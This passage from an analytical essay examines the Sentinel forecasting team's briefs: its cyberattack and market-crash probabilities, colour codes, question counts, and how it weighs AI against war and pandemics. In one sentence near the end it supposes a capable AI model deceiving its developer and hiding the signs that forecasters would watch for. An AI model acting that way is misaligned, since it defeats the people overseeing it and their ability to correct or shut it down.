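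Restricting access to Mythos was also a partial defence at best. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access within weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, performed about as well as Mythos on the institute's cyber tasks. The forecasters nevertheless gave only a 7% chance (5% to 8%) that OpenAI would withdraw GPT-5.5 from the public before 2027 because of its use in cyberattacks. In late June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that the threat was months away rather than years.

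The stock-market question requires a very large fall. The S&P 500 fell by about 26% in the worst ten trading days of the 2008 financial crisis, and since the Second World War only the October 1987 crash was worse over so short a period. One such fall in about 80 years suggests a yearly chance of a little over 1% from all causes combined. The forecasters gave a 1.6% chance to a fall caused by a cyberattack alone, so they must have thought the danger had grown considerably. The cause of a crash may also be hard to identify. The US was blockading Iranian ports at the time, and investors could easily have had both a war and a cyberattack to react to in the same two weeks.

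The third forecast from that week was the 95th percentile for damage, $78 billion, listed beside a "median" of $100 billion that apparently came from pooling the same answers in a second way. Together with the 14% chance of damage above $15 billion, the $78 billion figure implies that damage could become very large, because a roughly fivefold increase in damage reduces the probability only from 14% to 5%. If the next fivefold increase reduced it by the same proportion, damage of around $400 billion or more would still have a 1.8% chance. Two of the individual answers seem inconsistent. The forecaster with the lowest 95th percentile, $10 billion, should have given less than a 5% chance to damage above $15 billion, but the lowest estimate anyone gave for that question was 5%. Rounding may explain the difference.

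None of these questions requires the attackers to use AI. A worm written entirely by people would count, as would an attack by Iran's government with ordinary tools. If the damage exceeds $15 billion by April 2027, the forecasters will have identified a real danger, but the total won't show whether Mythos or any other model was responsible.

An attack can also rely heavily on AI but do little damage on this scale. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for most of the work in an espionage campaign. In the title of #46/2025, Sempere and colleagues listed the disruption of "AI-directed cyberattacks" after tensions between China and Japan and Iran's seizure of an oil tanker, and they gave the week a green mark. That ranking was reasonable for the harm done, but the incident was more important as a precursor, because it showed that attackers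 could already delegate much of their work to a model.

### Captured positions and "sold" models

Sempere sometimes goes further in his summaries of AI incidents than the underlying reports support. In April, Ukraine's President Zelensky claimed that military robots had captured a Russian position without soldiers or losses. Sempere attributed the claim to him, but then wrote that the event appeared to overturn the basic rule of warfare that only infantry can seize and hold ground. A single capture, announced by one side in a war, is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Seizing a position is also easier than holding it, and if people steered the robots remotely, the episode was mainly an advance in robotics rather than AI.

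In July, a reader caught a more serious mistake in Sentinel's brief, which said that OpenAI and Google "reportedly sold AI models to blacklisted China groups". The reader commented that this sounded as if the buyers had received the models themselves, including their weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run). In fact, Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had been commercial users of the models.

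A company that hands over a model's weights cannot take them back, and the buyer can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on its own computers. A customer with commercial access sends requests to the developer's system, so the developer can watch for abuse and close the account. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic could work only because foreign customers had this kind of access. Commercial access still carries some risk, because customers can train their own models on the answers they receive, which is called distillation.

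Hardware is closer to weights in this respect, since a government has little control over a chip once it has left the country. In #44/2025, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 34% chance (20% to 50%) that Nvidia would be allowed to sell its Blackwell chips directly to China before May 2026. Only the B30A and B300 counted, so the conditional permission DeepSeek received in January to buy the older H200 could not resolve the question.

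## How Sentinel weighs AI against war, pandemics and other catastrophes

Sentinel does not appear to have published a ranking of global risks or a total probability of an AI catastrophe. The closest it has come is a 2025 appeal in which rai and NunoSempere estimated that a fully funded Sentinel would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) from all causes combined by 0.035 percentage points, with a range of 0.004 to 0.11. The appeal also includes an example in which the world spends $20 billion to prevent a 10% existential risk, but the 10% is illustrative and not specific to AI.

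Readers have to infer the team's level of worry about AI from the briefs, whose questions, topic order and colour change from week to week.

### Questions and space

Four briefs from April and June 2026 show how the questions in the opening summary divide between topics:

| Brief | Colour | Main war news | Main AI news | Geopolitics questions | Technology and AI questions | Economy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
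| #14/2026 | Yellow | Trump threatens Iran's power plants | Claude Code leak | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| #15/2026 | Yellow | US to blockade Iranian ports | Anthropic announces Mythos | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| #16/2026 | Yellow | US seizes an Iranian cargo ship | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| #26/2026 | Green | US and Iran fight, then renew their ceasefire | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

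Of the 32 questions, 20 were about geopolitics, eight about AI and four about economics. The economic questions were also about the Iran war, since they covered the oil price or shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. But the geopolitics category includes American domestic politics, which accounted for five of the six questions in #16/2026.

The question counts are a poor measure of concern. Questions about a war are easy to write and settle, because anyone can count ships in a strait or check whether a blockade is still in force. A single question about the date of superintelligence may matter more than several of these. In #26/2026, Sentinel reported that deaths in an Ebola outbreak had risen from 256 to 360 in a week, but the summary had no question about disease.

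The audio edition gives another measure, because Sempere and colleagues list when each topic starts. Across seven briefs (#15/2026 and #17 to #22), the narrator spends about 35 minutes on geopolitics, nearly 20 on technology and AI, and 13.5 on biological risks. AI got more time than geopolitics only in #18, when the news included GPT-5.5's results on hacking tasks. Two weeks later, the summary opened with AI because the US and China had discussed AI guardrails, followed by the new Ebola emergency. The team therefore treats AI as a major topic every week, usually behind war and sometimes behind an outbreak.

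### The colour code

Sentinel's brief had a yellow mark in the week when the US attacked Iran and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. When a reader asked whether the mark was due to Iran or something else, Sempere confirmed in the comments that it was Iran. He added that the codes were "a bit undefined" but that it made sense to be more alert that week.

Later briefs fit that answer. Briefs #14 to #19 were all yellow, and all their titles mentioned Iran. The mark turned green in #20, on 18 May, and stayed green for the next two weeks, though AI had not become noticeably safer. GPT-5.5 was available to everyone, and companies had patched very few of the flaws Mythos had found. In late June the mark was green again, despite the restriction of GPT-5.6 and the Five Eyes agencies' warning.

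Sentinel does not always give fighting a yellow mark either. Around the same time, the US struck targets in Iran, and Iran attacked Bahrain and Kuwait, but the two sides had agreed to stop by the time the brief came out. In January, Sentinel's *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026) had a green mark even though Trump was saying military action against Iran was possible. The team seems to use yellow when it thinks a war could soon get much worse.

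An official health emergency isn't enough for Sentinel to give a yellow mark. Sentinel marked #20 green in the week that the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency over Ebola. In 2024, Sentinel labelled each update on its home page with a risk level, and it chose "Low" even after the WHO declared an emergency over mpox.

This is limited evidence that the colour follows war more than AI. All the yellow weeks above come from one conflict, so they are little more than a single case, and almost every week of either colour had worrying AI news. A green mark does not mean that the forecasters consider AI safe. If the mark is meant to show when readers should be more alert than usual, a danger present every week will rarely change it.

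### Two forecasts of 1.6%

In #16/2026, Sempere published two forecasts of 1.6%. One was for a cyberattack causing a stock-market crash within a year. The other was for a US civil war by 2030 if a voting compact between states did not take effect. The compact's members promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once they together hold enough votes to decide a presidential election.

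The deadlines are different, so the first step is to convert both forecasts to yearly rates. If the risk is the same every year, a probability *P* over *T* years corresponds to a yearly probability of

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

The start of 2030 is about 3.7 years after 20 April 2026, so the chance of civil war works out to about 0.43% a year. The cyberattack is nearly four times as likely in a given year, or nearly five times if "by 2030" includes 2030 itself.

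The condition about the compact hardly affects this. The forecasters gave a 12.5% chance that enough states would join by November 2028, and a 2% chance of civil war if the compact reached the threshold and stood. Even if it always stood, the overall chance would be 0.125 × 2% + 0.875 × 1.6%, or 1.65%. Assuming an even spread is less realistic, since a civil war seems more likely around a disputed election than in a quiet year.

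This comparison covers only how likely the two events are. The size of each risk is its probability multiplied by the average harm. The cyberattack is 3.7 times as likely in a given year, so it is the larger risk only if it does more than about 27% as much harm as a civil war. Neither question specifies a number of deaths, but the American Civil War killed more than 600,000 people. A market crash mainly destroys wealth, though an attack that could cause one might also shut down hospitals or power grids. Civil war is therefore probably the larger risk in this forecast, despite its lower yearly probability.

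The example is also an imperfect comparison between AI and war, because the attackers don't have to use AI and the question leaves out every other way AI could cause a disaster.

### Asking the same question about every danger

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, has tried to compare risks by fixing the level of harm in advance. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, it defined a catastrophe as any event that killed at least 10% of humanity within five years. The participants included superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, and experts on each risk.

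| Cause of a catastrophe by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert on that danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were a greater threat than AI, while the experts' figures put AI first, so a common definition makes a ranking possible but doesn't ensure agreement. The tournament's threshold of ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, far above Sentinel's own threshold of one million. A war that killed ten million people is the kind of event Sentinel watches for, but it would not count in the tournament.

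rai and NunoSempere think the institute does valuable work but is too slow for a crisis, because its academic publications take months or years. They prefer to have their own forecasters work a question out instead of polling experts, and they believe that they may also select forecasters better. Speed is a real advantage when a war can start over a weekend. It matters much less for a ranking of dangers over decades, where a survey that is a year old may still be useful.

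### Slow dangers in a weekly brief

In another survey by the institute, experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. There are about 1,200 weeks until 2050, so if the risk is spread evenly, the 2% is less than one in 50,000 per week. A forecaster who accepted that figure would have no reason to report a change in most weeks. But the chance that the US and Iran resume fighting can double within a week, so it makes sense for a weekly brief to give it more space, even if AI is the greater danger over the century.

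Familiar dangers have a further advantage over AI risk because they are easier to forecast. Forecasters can estimate the deaths from an Ebola outbreak using earlier outbreaks and the latest case counts, then check their estimates a few weeks later. They have no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a base rate, and a gradual loss of human control might never produce a headline that makes them consider it. The team's discussions may correct for this advantage, but the news the team reads will tend to reinforce it.

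Sentinel's founders would reply that long-range work has a more serious weakness. Sempere and Sur (2024), in *Sentinel Funding Memo*, argued that many projects against existential risk rest on models of the world that cannot be checked against events for years. If a model is wrong, the people who rely on it may find out too late. The worst events are also often ones that nobody foresaw. Good forecasters have a strong record over periods of months. The best chance to influence a crisis may also come while it is happening, when the details are known and powerful people are making decisions.

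Sempere and Sur's own example was a government or group using AI persuasion on a large scale for the first time, perhaps to cause a needless evacuation of a city as a distraction from another operation. Sentinel's forecasters would notice small tests and alert an emergency team, which would try to trace the source and build tools to detect the messages. The founders admitted that any scenario they could describe was relatively easy to imagine.

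This is a good argument for having some people watch for near-term dangers. It works less well for dangers whose remedies take years. Learning two weeks earlier that its most capable model is deceiving it may help a company shut the model down, but it will not give the company a reliable way to train an honest one. A very capable system might also hide the signs that forecasters would look for.

The argument also depends on someone acting on the warning. By November 2025, rai and NunoSempere had scaled back emergency response for lack of money. They wanted $130,000 for an alert system and its first year of operation, and $100,000 for a fund they could spend within a day. Without an emergency team, the value of early warning depends mainly on the brief's readers acting on it. Some of them work at AI companies and in the US government.

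### Sempere's own view of AI risk

Sempere's distrust of long chains of argument is older than Sentinel. His January 2023 essay, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, described his unease with very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He thought that arguments with many steps and imprecise concepts deserved more uncertainty than their supporters gave them. He also suspected a selection effect, in which people who worry about AI put more effort into finding and spreading arguments for danger than other people put into finding the flaws. He still considered the risk important, and objected mainly to treating disaster as almost certain.

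The 2024 memo is more urgent in tone. Sempere and Sur start from "serious risks to humanity's continued survival in the near future", a phrase that covers more than AI. But Sempere hadn't abandoned his earlier objection, because the memo's complaint about untested models is much the same. Someone who believes both that AI might kill everyone and that nobody can calculate the chance with much confidence might well prefer to watch for trouble as it develops.

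These are Sempere's personal views and not an estimate by the team.

### AI as a cause of war

The division between AI and war is also partly artificial. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its principles for choosing targets to allow AI a larger role in future. A person now starts each action, but the revised principles allow for "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and say that faster warfare and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. An official told reporters that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets by itself. Sentinel covered this under the United States in #26/2026, so a count of items listed under AI would miss it.

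On *The Sentinel Podcast*, Sur discussed how this might develop with Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Scharre expects some of the largest effects in command and control, which is how an army gathers information and coordinates its forces. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American bombing damaged Iraqi communications so badly that commanders were responding to positions the Americans had already left. An army that uses AI to understand the battlefield faster than its enemy could leave that enemy reacting just as late, even without better weapons.

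Scharre thinks commanders might hand control to AI gradually. They could start by using programs for logistics, then have AI draft plans for them to review, and eventually trust those plans because they keep turning out better than the commanders' own. No step requires anyone to decide that machines should run the war. Scharre also pointed out that combat has lulls because soldiers need rest, and AI systems don't need any. Fewer lulls would leave political leaders less time to stop a war from escalating, which is especially dangerous between countries with nuclear weapons.

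Some fully autonomous drones would need little computing power. When Sempere asked whether they would require much better chips, Scharre answered that a simple version only has to lock onto a group of pixels and keep it in the centre of the image until impact. Export controls on advanced chips would do little to prevent such simple drones.

It is harder to say whether such weapons make war more likely. Drones are deadly to troops in the open, which seems to help an attacker, but in Ukraine they have made it difficult to gather a force large enough to attack. Scharre therefore prefers narrower questions, such as whether a technology favors striking first. Missiles favor a first strike against ships, but nuclear-armed submarines discourage one because they survive a surprise attack and can retaliate.

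Sentinel would class a war that AI helped to start or accelerate under both war and AI. Adding the probability of catastrophe from war to the probability of catastrophe from AI would count such a war twice, so anyone ranking the risks would need a rule for these cases, even with a complete set of forecasts.
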